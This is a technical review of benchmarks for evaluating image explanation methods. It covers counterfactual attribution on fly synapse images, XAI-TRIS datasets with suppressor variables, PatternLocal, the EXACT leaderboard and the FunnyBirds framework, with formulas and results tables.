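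To check the features for GABA, acetylcholine and glutamate, annotators who didn't know the network's predictions outlined the clefts, vesicles and T-bars (T-shaped structures at the point of release) in 222 real images. Acetylcholine synapses did have brighter clefts than the other two kinds. Glutamate synapses had larger vesicles than GABA synapses and darker T-bars than acetylcholine synapses.

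The annotators' measurements don't depend on the generator or the DAC score. They show that the real classes differ in these features, and the pixel swaps provide evidence that the classifier responds to them. The vesicle comparison is less certain than it looks because it treats all the vesicles in one synapse as independent measurements. The case for the method would be stronger if the annotators had also measured features it didn't pick out and found no difference between the classes, which would suggest that the method is selective.

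### QuAC copies in the other direction

In December 2024, Adjavon, Eckstein and three colleagues released a preprint on QuAC ("quantitative attributions with counterfactuals"), a revision of DAC. DAC needed a separate CycleGAN for each pair of classes, or 45 for the ten digits and 15 for the six neurotransmitters, and each took about five days to train on one graphics card. QuAC uses a StarGAN, in which one generator can handle all the classes.

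QuAC also reverses the copying, taking the important changes from the generated image and putting them into the real one, according to Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?*. It tries 100 thresholds and looks for the smallest mask with the largest effect on the classifier. Most of the final counterfactual is therefore a real image, and it leaves out the generator's unnecessary changes, which in one example included an altered cell membrane.

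According to Funke Lab's *Interacting with QuAC results*, QuAC can merge the results of several heatmap methods, choose the highest-scoring one for each image, and sort the images by that score. The top examples then rank high partly because their explanations are good and partly by chance. They are fine for collecting hypotheses, provided that someone tests those hypotheses on other images, as the annotators did with the clefts. But their scores would overstate how well the method works overall.

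Adjavon and her colleagues tested QuAC on artificial images of cells with different levels of protein clumping (Funke Lab, *QuAC*). The lab made this dataset, *Fictus aggregatum*, so that the differences between the classes would be known. Funke Lab's *Example gallery* reports that QuAC's changes to the images generally matched the known differences, although it sometimes recovered them in surprising ways.

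Funke Lab also used QuAC to investigate a persistent mistake. Kenyon cells, which are involved in the fly's sense of smell, release acetylcholine, but the classifier overwhelmingly labels their synapses as dopamine. The lab translated images of these synapses into ones that the classifier labels as acetylcholine, then annotated the changes in 100 high-scoring examples. Three of the common changes were already known to separate acetylcholine from dopamine in synapses that the classifier gets right. The network therefore seems to use the same criteria for Kenyon cell synapses as for others, and they look like dopamine synapses by those criteria.

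An ordinary heatmap could have marked the cleft in these images, but it couldn't have shown that the cleft needed to be longer or shorter. Cleft length is one of the features QuAC identified, and biologists can test it. In flies, a longer cleft goes with more receiving cells, which they can count from the fly's wiring diagram. Funke Lab says the prevalence of the new synapse features is still under investigation.

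### Released data and later work

The DAC-Method code repository provides the images, translated pairs and trained networks from 2021, so researchers can score a new heatmap method on the original pairs. In January 2025, Adjavon, Eckstein and Funke rereleased Disc-B as *Discriminative Attribution Dataset B*, a benchmark for explanation methods that comes with a trained classifier. *Self-Supervised Learning of Synapse Types from EM Images* (October 2025) still listed QuAC as a preprint in its references.

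*Learn to Rank* (2026), which introduces a new heatmap method, still scores it with simple reference images (black, average-colour and blurred). In medicine, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) applies integrated gradients with a generated counterfactual in place of the black image. One version averages the result over 50 different counterfactuals of the same input. This could help with Disc-A too, where a single counterfactual picks out one triangle more or less arbitrarily. Averaging over many would spread the credit across all the triangles and the empty places where another could appear, which is closer to how an odd or even count works.

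## XAI-TRIS, shapes placed in distracting backgrounds

The researchers who studied fly synapses suspected that their heatmaps were marking distractors, such as the thickness of the tissue slice. But a classifier can have a good reason to use a distractor. If a feature has no link to the class but shares its noise with a feature that does, the classifier can use the first to cancel the noise in the second. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. XAI-TRIS is a group of image datasets built to find out what explanation methods do with suppressors. (XAI is short for explainable AI, and the rest of the name comes from Tetris, whose pieces appear in the images.)

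### Two measurements with the same noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain the problem with two measurements:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $z$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and $d$ is noise unrelated to the class. Someone who knows only $x_2$ can only guess the class, while knowing only $x_1$ helps but still leads to mistakes. For example, if $z$ is −1 and $d$ is 3, then $x_1$ is 2, which looks like the positive class. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ equals $z$, so it always gives the right class.

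The best rule therefore gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of −1. Anyone who reads the size of a weight as importance will conclude that the two measurements matter equally. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of −3 in this example, so $x_2$ gets the larger score in absolute value even though it carries no class information.

In real data the noise in the two measurements rarely matches exactly. If it has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best weights have the ratio

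$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated, and it can exceed the weight of the informative measurement.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a range of explanation methods on this problem, and most of the methods gave the suppressor a nonzero score. So did pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness that removes a feature and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, removing $x_1$ increases the error by 1.02 and removing $x_2$ increases it by 0.25, by their formula. An explanation that ignored $x_2$ would therefore score lower on this test.

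An older method called Pattern gives the suppressor a score of zero. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. In the example, the output is $z$, and $x_2$ is unrelated to $z$, so their covariance is zero.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is roughly 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A healthy person who ate 110 grams would have a reading of about 129, and so would a diabetic who ate 10 grams. A good model therefore has to take breakfast into account, even though one breakfast has no bearing on whether someone has diabetes.

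### T and L shapes in noise

Benedict Clark, Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe built XAI-TRIS to create the same situation in images. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the classes depend on two Tetris pieces, a T and an L, each made of four square blocks. There are four problems:

- **Fixed position.** The image has a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative.** The shapes and places are the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it.
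- **Moved and rotated.** A smaller T or L appears at a random place, turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR.** Both shapes are in every image. In one class, the program adds both to the background or subtracts both. In the other, it adds one and subtracts the other.

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, a paper about a testing platform that uses these datasets, give the mixing formula for all but the multiplicative problem:

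$$x = \alpha\, R(H(a)) + (1-\alpha)\, G(\eta)$$

Here $a$ is the shape, $H$ slightly blurs its edges, and $R$ moves and rotates it in the third problem and does nothing in the others. The background starts as random noise $\eta$, which $G$ may smooth. The program scales the shape and the background to the same overall strength before mixing them, so $\alpha$ sets how visible the shape is. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the background has four times the weight of the shape. In the multiplicative problem, the formula is $x = (1 - \alpha R(H(a)))\,G(\eta)$, so the shape weakens the background it covers.

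Each problem comes with three backgrounds, which makes twelve datasets. The first is white noise, where every pixel is independent of the others. The second is the same noise after a wide blur, and the third consists of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection.

The blur creates the suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, who used the datasets in 2025, set its standard deviation to 10 pixels. Away from the borders, the correlation between two background pixels is then about 0.94 when they are 5 pixels apart and about 0.37 when they are 20 apart. A pixel inside the T contains the shape plus noise, like $x_1$, and a pixel just outside it contains almost the same noise without the shape, like $x_2$. A network can subtract the second from the first to make the shape clearer. This doesn't work with white noise, because the pixels outside the shape contain no information about the noise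 inside it.

### Scoring a heatmap against the shape

The ground truth is the set of pixels that the shape covers. For the fixed problems it includes the positions of both shapes, because the absence of an L is as informative as the presence of a T. This is a sensible way to handle the problem of absence seen in Disc-B, but it relies on the two positions staying the same throughout the dataset.

Three scores compare a heatmap with this ground truth. All of them ignore the signs of the heatmap's values.

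Precision is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that are true, where $k$ is the number of true pixels. In the fixed problem, the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before the blur, so a random map would have a precision of about 0.125. The moved shapes cover only 64 pixels, so a random map would score about 0.016. The same precision is therefore further above chance for the moved shapes than for the fixed ones.

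The earth mover's distance treats the heatmap as a pile of earth and measures how far it has to travel to cover the true pixels evenly. If $\text{OT}(s, F)$ is the smallest total of amount times distance for the heatmap $s$ and the true pixels $F$, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the distance between opposite corners, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{OT}(s, F)}{\delta_{\max}}$$

A perfect map scores 1, but a map that puts all its importance an average of 9 pixels from where it belongs still scores about 0.90, so small differences near the top of the scale can matter.

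The last score is the share of a heatmap's total importance that falls on true pixels. Clark and colleagues include it because a network may use only part of a shape. If the network recognises the T by one block, a heatmap that marks only that block gets full marks on this score but not on the earth mover's distance.

Four simple maps that ignore the model serve as baselines. They are random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of two edge filters. The Sobel filter measures how fast brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and the Laplace filter measures how fast that change varies.

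### Sixteen methods and an edge filter

Clark, Wilming and Haufe tested sixteen explanation methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. The methods included LIME, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output among its units, working back layer by layer to the pixels.

Smoothed backgrounds usually lowered the scores, as expected from the suppressor argument. No method was best in every case, and heatmaps for different architectures could differ greatly even when the models were about equally accurate. On the moved and XOR problems with smoothed backgrounds, an edge filter that used no information about the model beat nearly all of the methods.

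The edge filter does well largely because a blurred background has no sharp edges, so almost all the edges in the picture belong to the shape. When Gjølbye and his co-authors ran the same filters on brain scans with soft-edged artificial lesions, the advantage disappeared.

The choice of ground truth also helps the filter. A T and an L share a straight bar of three blocks and differ only in where the fourth block attaches, so the two classes are easy to confuse in the moved problem. A contrastive explanation might mark only the fourth block and the place where the other shape would have it. The scores count all four blocks as correct, so the object's outline is a good answer here, though it was a wrong one for the duck-rabbit. Counting the bar is defensible, since a network needs it to determine where the fourth block attaches. But the benchmark then tests whether a method can find the object,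 not whether it finds what separates the two classes.

Still, matching the edge filter's score on these images doesn't show that a method explains anything about the network, and most of the methods scored lower than the filter.

### Suppression or salience?

If suppressors lower the scores, removing the correlations between pixels should raise them. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with whitening, a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated. The researchers applied five whitening techniques to a small version of the smoothed-noise datasets, with images of 8 by 8 pixels, and trained new models on the transformed images.

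Three of the techniques, which transform all the pixels together in a symmetric way, brought precision and the earth mover's score nearly back to the level seen with white noise, averaged over all explanation methods and problems. The other two helped less. One works through the pixels in order, and the other subtracts from each pixel what the rest predict. The improvement also varied a lot between explanation methods.

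Whitening doesn't make suppressors go away, however. Suppose $z$ and $d$ in the two-measurement example have the same variance. The most common symmetric technique, sphering, then turns the measurements into

$$\tilde{x}_1 = 0.89z + 0.45d, \qquad \tilde{x}_2 = -0.45z + 0.89d$$

and the best rule weights them 2 to −1 instead of 1 to −1. The second feature has lost half its relative weight but has gained some information about the class. A heatmap that marks it is now right about the transformed data, and the benchmark still counts it as a mistake, because the pixel in the same place was outside the shape in the original image.

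A rival explanation for the low scores is that heatmaps simply highlight whatever stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks on 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had one, and in a third, none did. They then compared the heatmaps that five methods produced for the same test pictures with and without the watermark.

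The networks learned different things. The first group reached an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture) of 0.92 on data like their training data, but only 0.79 on data where the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to the watermarked area, while the watermark's link with the class in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a Laplace filter.

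Some of the importance that heatmaps give to the watermark may reflect its effect on the networks. The performance of networks trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had one, so the watermark did affect them, and a heatmap that marks it is correct about the model. This argument is weaker for the networks trained on evenly distributed watermarks, because their performance barely changed.

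Given the salience finding, the lower XAI-TRIS scores on smoothed backgrounds don't prove that suppressors caused the drop. Smoothing also creates large bright and dark patches, which heatmaps could highlight for the same reason they highlight a watermark. Whitening can't separate the two explanations, because it removes the patches along with the correlations.

### Is it an error to highlight a suppressor?

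The benchmark's designers say it is. Wilming and colleagues adopt a minimum condition for importance, that a feature may count as important only if it has a statistical association with the class:

$$x_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, defend the condition by considering what people want from explanations. A doctor who sees importance on healthy tissue may reject a model that works well. A scientist may follow up a gene unrelated to the disease. An auditor who finds weight on a protected attribute, such as sex, may conclude that a hiring model discriminates, when the model is using the attribute to remove its influence from another feature.

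The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should show what the model uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued for this before XAI-TRIS existed, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They compared two versions of Shapley values, which score a feature by how much the output changes on average when the feature becomes known. The "interventional" version ignores correlations between features and credits only features that the model uses. The "observational" version accounts for correlations and can credit a feature that the model doesn't use.

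Chen and colleagues tested the rankings on loan data by setting each applicant's top-ranked features to average values. The model's estimate of default risk fell much further when they used the interventional ranking, so that ranking would be more useful to a rejected applicant. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and found more of those genes with the observational ranking. They conclude that the choice depends on the application, though they call being true to the model "the best choice for most applications of explainable AI".

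Their distinction doesn't correspond neatly to the dispute about suppressors. As expected, the interventional version gives $x_2$ full credit in the rule $x_1 - x_2$. But the observational version, which is true to the data in their sense, doesn't avoid the problem either. Martin and Haufe show that a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes under observational Shapley values.

Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a feature. If an experimenter edits $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, the output of $x_1 - x_2$ changes, so by this test the model uses $x_2$. If the noise $d$ changes, as when the light changes in a real scene, both measurements move together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues have this second kind of change in mind when they question whether such a model bases its decision on $x_2$ at all. Deleting pixels is a change of the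 first kind, and rendering a new Two4Two picture with another background is closer to the second.

The XOR problem exposes a difficulty with the designers' condition, which Haufe and colleagues state for one feature at a time. In each class, the program adds the T to half the images and subtracts it from the other half, so with a noise background, any single pixel inside the T has the same distribution in both classes. The pixel has no association with the class on its own, so under the condition it can't be important. Yet the benchmark rightly counts it as a true pixel, because the signs of the T and the L together determine the class.

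Martin and Haufe acknowledge that looking at features one by one misses information that exists only in combination. But considering combinations gives suppressors credit again, because $x_2$ does help to predict the class when $x_1$ is known. They propose a version of Shapley values that treats the other features as if someone had set them by hand, which breaks the misleading link. In the diabetes example, breakfast then gets no credit. Using this method requires knowing what causes what in the data, which is known for the images constructed for XAI-TRIS but not for the pixels of an ordinary photograph.

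Haufe and colleagues accept that an explanation can be correct in different senses, and that a developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs a list of every input the model uses. An explanation that left out breakfast would be wrong for that developer.

The low scores on smoothed backgrounds are therefore good evidence that users shouldn't read a heatmap as a list of features that indicate the class, but poor evidence that the heatmaps are unfaithful, because using the suppressors helps the networks classify the images. Clark and colleagues say in the EXACT paper that their comparison ideally requires a model to learn only the shapes, but that in practice models also use other pixels. The white-noise images are a better test of faithfulness, since they contain no suppressors that could justify a heatmap marking pixels outside the shape as important. Testing explanations on networks designed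 to use known features avoids the problem altogether.

### PatternLocal, a method that discounts suppressors

If highlighting suppressors is an error, the obvious remedy is to extend Pattern from linear models to neural networks. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, do this with a method called PatternLocal. It starts with a simple linear model that imitates the network near one image, such as LIME's, with weights $w$ and output $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$. It then goes back to the training images, gives more weight to those that resemble the image, and computes

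$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, \tilde{y})}{\text{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when few images are nearby. Because the covariance is with the imitation's output and not with the true class, the result still depends on the model. This also lets it credit pixels in the XOR problem, where no pixel is associated with the class by itself.

They illustrate it with three measurements, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Its gradient with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, which is almost never zero, whereas PatternLocal's formula gives $x_3$ exactly zero. PatternLocal gives this zero only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to keep the correlations of the whole dataset. In a very small, round neighbourhood, the three measurements are almost uncorrelated,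 and PatternLocal returns the weights it started from.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested the fixed, XOR and moved problems from XAI-TRIS with both kinds of noise, and plotted the scores over a range of signal strengths. PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods on XOR, and on the moved shapes with white noise. On the moved shapes with smoothed noise, it was level with the edge filters or behind them, but still well ahead of the other explanation methods.

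Another test kept the signal strength at 0.2 in the XOR problem and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. As the share of smoothed noise rose, every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same. Because PatternLocal is designed to discount suppressors, this is some of the better evidence that suppressors lower the scores.

The comparison favours PatternLocal in one respect. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings on a separate set of images to bring its heatmaps as close as possible to the true pixels. PatternLocal has four such settings, LIME has one, and several of the others have none. This tuning isn't possible on real photographs, because the true pixels aren't known.

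Their results on the brain scans are more mixed. The scans are real, but the lesions are artificial, and the two classes are round and irregular lesions. The table gives the earth mover's distance, an error for which lower is better, and the share of importance that falls on the lesions. The last two columns count only places that scored above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

| Map | Error, whole map | Share on lesions, whole map | Error, top scores | Share on lesions, top scores |
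|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3.1% | 0.102 | 17.3% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 2.9% | 0.196 | 2.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 10.6% | 0.166 | 46.2% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4.4% | 0.185 | 0.0% |

Over the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than integrated gradients and even the Laplace filter. It had the smallest error when only the top scores were counted, but integrated gradients put a much larger share of its importance on the lesions, though this varied greatly from scan to scan. PatternLocal and LIME worked with patches of pixels here, which can't follow the outline of a small lesion. PatternLocal improves on LIME, the method it builds on, but the results on these scans don't support the paper's conclusion that it consistently outperforms existing methods.

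PatternLocal also needs aligned training images, since it compares the same place across many images. Brain scans are usually aligned, but most photographs aren't.

### EXACT, a public leaderboard

Researchers usually choose for themselves which rival methods to test against, so results from different papers are hard to compare. EXACT, the Explainable AI Comparison Toolkit, is meant to solve this. Clark and colleagues presented a prototype in 2024, with plans for Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, to host it.

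A user picks a dataset, downloads the training images, a trained model and a code template, and then uploads an explanation method. The platform runs the method on hidden test images, computes the three scores, and adds the results to a leaderboard that already includes popular methods. Everyone explains the same trained models, so differences in the scores come from the explanation methods.

At that stage Clark and colleagues had tried the prototype only with XAI-TRIS. They planned to add the brain scans and a simpler dataset of 8 by 8 pixels, and later text and tables. In the simpler dataset, two blobs on the left depend on the class, two along the top don't, and the two patterns overlap in the top left corner. The designers therefore know exactly which pixels are suppressors and how strong they are, but they don't know this for the blurred backgrounds in XAI-TRIS.

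The leaderboard's scoring follows the designers' view in the dispute, so a method scores lower for showing a suppressor even if the model relies on it. A method that ignores the model could also score well. For example, an edge filter submitted as an explanation method would rank near the top on the moved shapes with smoothed noise. The randomized-weights test by Adebayo and colleagues would detect such an entry.

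## FunnyBirds, artificial birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds is a set of computer-rendered cartoon birds whose parts an experimenter can remove one at a time. Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth of TU Darmstadt introduced the birds in *FunnyBirds*. They measure how much each part affects the network's output and compare the explanation with that measurement. XAI-TRIS instead compares a heatmap with the shape its designers planted, whether or not the network relied on all of that shape.

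### Fifty species from 26 parts

Every bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail on a neutral body. Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 6 kinds of wings and 9 tails. These 26 parts can be combined into 2,592 different birds, and they picked 50 of these at random as the classes. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

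With only four beaks for 50 classes, many birds have the same beak. Two birds chosen at random share 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/9 ≈ 1.1 parts on average, so a typical pair differs in about four parts out of five. Of the 1,225 pairs of classes, we expect only about 10 to differ in a single part. Most pairs are therefore easier to tell apart than Peeky and Stretchy. The dataset is useful for testing contrast because the experimenter knows exactly which parts any two classes share.

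### Removing a part and rendering the bird again

To find out how much the tail matters, the experimenter has the program render the same scene without it and measures how far the logit of the bird's class falls. If the logit falls from 20 to 14 without the tail but only to 19.5 without the eyes, the tail matters much more than the eyes.

Painting the tail's pixels black would leave the kind of hole that Sundararajan and colleagues objected to, and the hole would still be shaped like a tail. The new rendering shows whatever was behind the tail.

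A network trained only on complete birds could respond unreliably to a bird without a tail. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed zero to five random parts from each bird in half of the training images. An incomplete bird can fit several classes, so they trained the networks to give equal probability to every class that has all the remaining parts.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, found that this kind of training can make a big difference with ordinary photographs. When they blanked out the patches whose loss hurt accuracy most, a standard network classified 41.9% of the photographs correctly. After further training in which half the photographs had a random patch blanked out, it classified 54.0% correctly, and its accuracy on intact photographs hardly changed. Part of the original drop must therefore have come from the blank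 patches themselves rather than from the loss of what they covered.

Even a clean removal measures the effect of only one part at a time. If either the tail or the wings alone would keep the logit high, removing just one barely changes the logit. Both then look unimportant, although removing both would change the answer. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because most explanation methods also score features one by one.

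### Turning explanations into part scores

To compare heatmaps with prototypes and other explanations, Hesse and colleagues convert every explanation into a list of important parts and, where possible, a score for each part:

- **Heatmaps.** A part's score is the sum of the pixel scores inside its outline, plus a narrow margin for the edges. The part counts as important if it has more than a certain share of the heatmap's total.
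- **LIME.** A part counts as important if enough of its pixels lie in the patches LIME selects. LIME also gives each patch a coefficient, but the conversion ignores it, so the parts get no scores.
- **Prototypes.** The program draws a box around each matching patch and fills it with the similarity score times the prototype's weight for the class. It then adds up the values inside each part.

The cut-off for "important" is set automatically to balance marking the parts that matter against leaving out those that don't. Hesse and colleagues urge caution when comparing different types of explanation, because there may be no single correct way to do the conversion.

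### Two tests on one bird

Suppose a picture shows a bird with a hooked beak, round eyes, webbed feet, striped wings and a fan-shaped tail, with two objects in the background. Two other classes, also invented for this example, share some of these parts. "Fantail" has the same beak and tail, "Paddler" has the same feet and wings, and neither has the same eyes.

The test for distractors, called distractibility, removes each part and each background object in turn. A part or object counts as irrelevant if removing it lowers the logit of the bird's own class by less than 5%. Suppose the eyes and both background objects are irrelevant. A heatmap that marks the eyes as important but neither object has marked one of the three irrelevant things, so it scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Higher scores are better, but an explanation that marks nothing would score 1, so Hesse and colleagues combine this test with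 others that check whether the explanation marks enough.

The 5% limit makes it risky to compare networks. A drop of 0.6 from a logit of 10 is 6% and counts as relevant. If every logit were 10 higher, the probabilities would be the same, but the same drop would be only 3% and would count as irrelevant.

The other test, target sensitivity, compares the heatmaps for Fantail and Paddler on the same picture. The beak and tail should score higher on the Fantail map, and the feet and wings higher on the Paddler map.

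| Parts in the picture | Score on Fantail map | Score on Paddler map |
|---|---|---|
| Beak and tail | 7 | 3 |
| Feet and wings | 3 | 8 |

Both comparisons come out right here, so the picture scores 1. Over $N$ pictures, the score is

$$\text{TS} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big([a_1 > a_2] + [b_2 > b_1]\big)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the scores of the first class's parts on the maps for the first and second class, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the same for the second class's parts, and a bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Hesse and colleagues use only pictures where the network itself passes a similar check. Removing the beak and tail must lower the Fantail logit more than removing the feet and wings does, and the reverse must hold for Paddler.

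An edge filter would score 0 because it gives the same map for every class, so the two scores always tie. If the Paddler map were the Fantail map with every value halved, one comparison would be right and the other wrong, for a score of 0.5. Random maps also average 0.5, so a method has to score well above that to show that it picks out the right parts for each class.

### Results for 24 combinations

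Hesse and colleagues tested six methods on each of three networks. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. They also tested two methods made for transformers and four networks designed to be easier to explain. In each cell of the table, the first number is distractibility and the second is target sensitivity. A dash means that the test couldn't be run.

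| Explanation | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Own design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.91 | |
| Integrated gradients, signs removed | 0.97 / 0.84 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.74 | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.91 / 0.48 | |
| RISE | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.83 / 0.75 | |
| Input × gradient | 0.94 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.43 / 0.67 | |
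| LIME | 0.92 / – | 0.78 / – | 0.85 / – | |
| Rollout | | | 0.80 / – | |
| Chefer LRP | | | 0.90 / 0.95 | |
| BagNet | | | | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| B-cos | | | | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| X-DNN | | | | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| ProtoPNet | | | | 0.58 / 0.46 |

RISE hides random areas of the picture and records how the output changes. Rollout follows a transformer's attention between patches. Because that attention doesn't depend on the class, Rollout has no target sensitivity score. BagNet has the best score on target sensitivity. It classifies small patches separately and combines the results, so a heatmap suits it unusually well.

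A method can score well on one test and poorly on the other. Grad-CAM on the transformer rarely marked irrelevant things (0.91), but its maps for two classes were no better than chance at picking out the right parts (0.48). Scores also depend heavily on the network. All six general methods marked more irrelevant things on ResNet-50 than on VGG16, though the 5% limit could account for some of that gap.

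Removing the signs from integrated gradients lowered its target sensitivity by 0.08 to 0.17. Hesse and colleagues suspect that negative scores help identify regions that don't belong to a class. For instance, the striped wings count against Fantail, but a map without signs shows them as important. The XAI-TRIS scores don't depend on signs, so they can't measure this difference.

Small differences in the table mean little. When Hesse and colleagues retrained networks from a different random start, target sensitivity changed by up to 0.04 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for input × gradient.

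All the methods did worse at ranking the parts. The ranking test correlates the part scores with the measured drops in the logit, then rescales the result so that 0.5 means no correlation. Integrated gradients on ResNet-50 scored 0.59, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.18, and the best combination of method and network scored 0.79. The methods may be poor at ranking, or one number per part may be too simple to describe what the network does.

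Hesse and colleagues also examined a contrastive method that swaps patches of features between two birds until the predicted class changes. Even when the birds had the same pose and differed in only one part, the method made an average of 1.65 swaps between patches with no part in common, such as an eye and a neck. These swaps are confusing for people, but they may still correctly show what changes the network's prediction.

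### A coding error and ProtoPNet's low scores

ProtoPNet performed badly in the original results, and Hesse and colleagues attributed this to its poor localisation. Of 1,000 patches it highlighted, 26.3% touched no part of the bird and 18.5% contained four or five parts.

In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) objected to the boxes. ProtoPNet computes a detailed similarity map for each prototype, and a box drawn from that map can cover nearly the whole bird. In one case the eyes scored 333 with the box and 0 with the similarity map.

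After their paper was accepted, they also found an error in the FunnyBirds code. Their corrected figures show the effect of this error separately from the effect of the boxes.

| ProtoPNet score | Original | Error fixed | Error fixed, similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Ranking of parts | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Opłatek and colleagues maintain that their conclusions still hold, and the similarity maps do improve all three scores. But most of the gain in ranking came from fixing the error. ProtoPNet is one of the better methods for ranking parts, but its target sensitivity is still low.

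Later papers still use the old figures. *SIC* (2025), which introduces a network that classifies pictures by their similarity to training examples, lists ProtoPNet with 0.24 and 0.46. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall score of 0.73 for its prototype network and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. Applying the same averaging to the corrected scores gives ProtoPNet 0.69 with boxes and 0.74 with similarity maps, so ProtoQuant's lead shrinks to 0.04 with boxes and disappears with similarity maps.

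### Newer methods on the same birds

SIC itself did well on ResNet-50, with 0.97 for distractibility and 0.95 for target sensitivity. Most other recent entries are heatmap methods. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) changes how integrated gradients divides each step's change in output among the pixels. On ResNet-50, this change raised distractibility from 0.81 to 0.87, but target sensitivity was already 0.98, with almost no room to improve.

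The comparison also includes a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred picture. It scored between 0.49 and 0.58 for target sensitivity on the three networks, so its maps barely separate one class's parts from another's. Another method, IDGI, squares the gradients, so it can't distinguish pixels that count for a class from pixels that count against it. It still scored 0.92 to 0.96, which suggests that a method can do well on this test without signed pixel scores.

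In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) combine heatmaps with named concepts and report a target sensitivity of 0.92 on ResNet-50, the best in their table. The table leaves out integrated gradients, which scored 0.98 on that network in 2023. They also gave ConEx the five kinds of bird part as its concepts, the same units that the benchmark scores. They report 0.68 for Grad-CAM, while Hesse and colleagues reported 0.78, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

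*DECAF* (You, 2026) gradually reveals two versions of a picture, one with a feature and one without it, and tracks the difference in the network's output. This can expose a background object that affects the network only while the picture is incomplete. The distractibility test would count such an object as irrelevant. On FunnyBirds, DECAF beat the general-purpose heatmap methods tested in the paper.

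### Cartoon birds, whole parts and unusual training

The birds are much simpler than real ones. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. This suggests that the simple backgrounds matter little, but the results still may not carry over to photographs in which the differences between species are subtle or partly hidden. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds together with tests on natural images.

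Scoring whole parts also hides details within them. A network may recognise a beak by its colour or its tip, but a heatmap that marks the wrong half of the beak gets the same part score as one that marks the right half. Two4Two, by contrast, can test colour and shape separately.

Training with missing parts also makes the networks unusual. An ordinary classifier could learn to rely on the tail and wings and ignore the feet. A FunnyBirds network is sometimes trained to identify which classes remain possible when a bird has only its feet, which encourages it to learn every part. Explanation methods may do better or worse on networks that use fewer parts.

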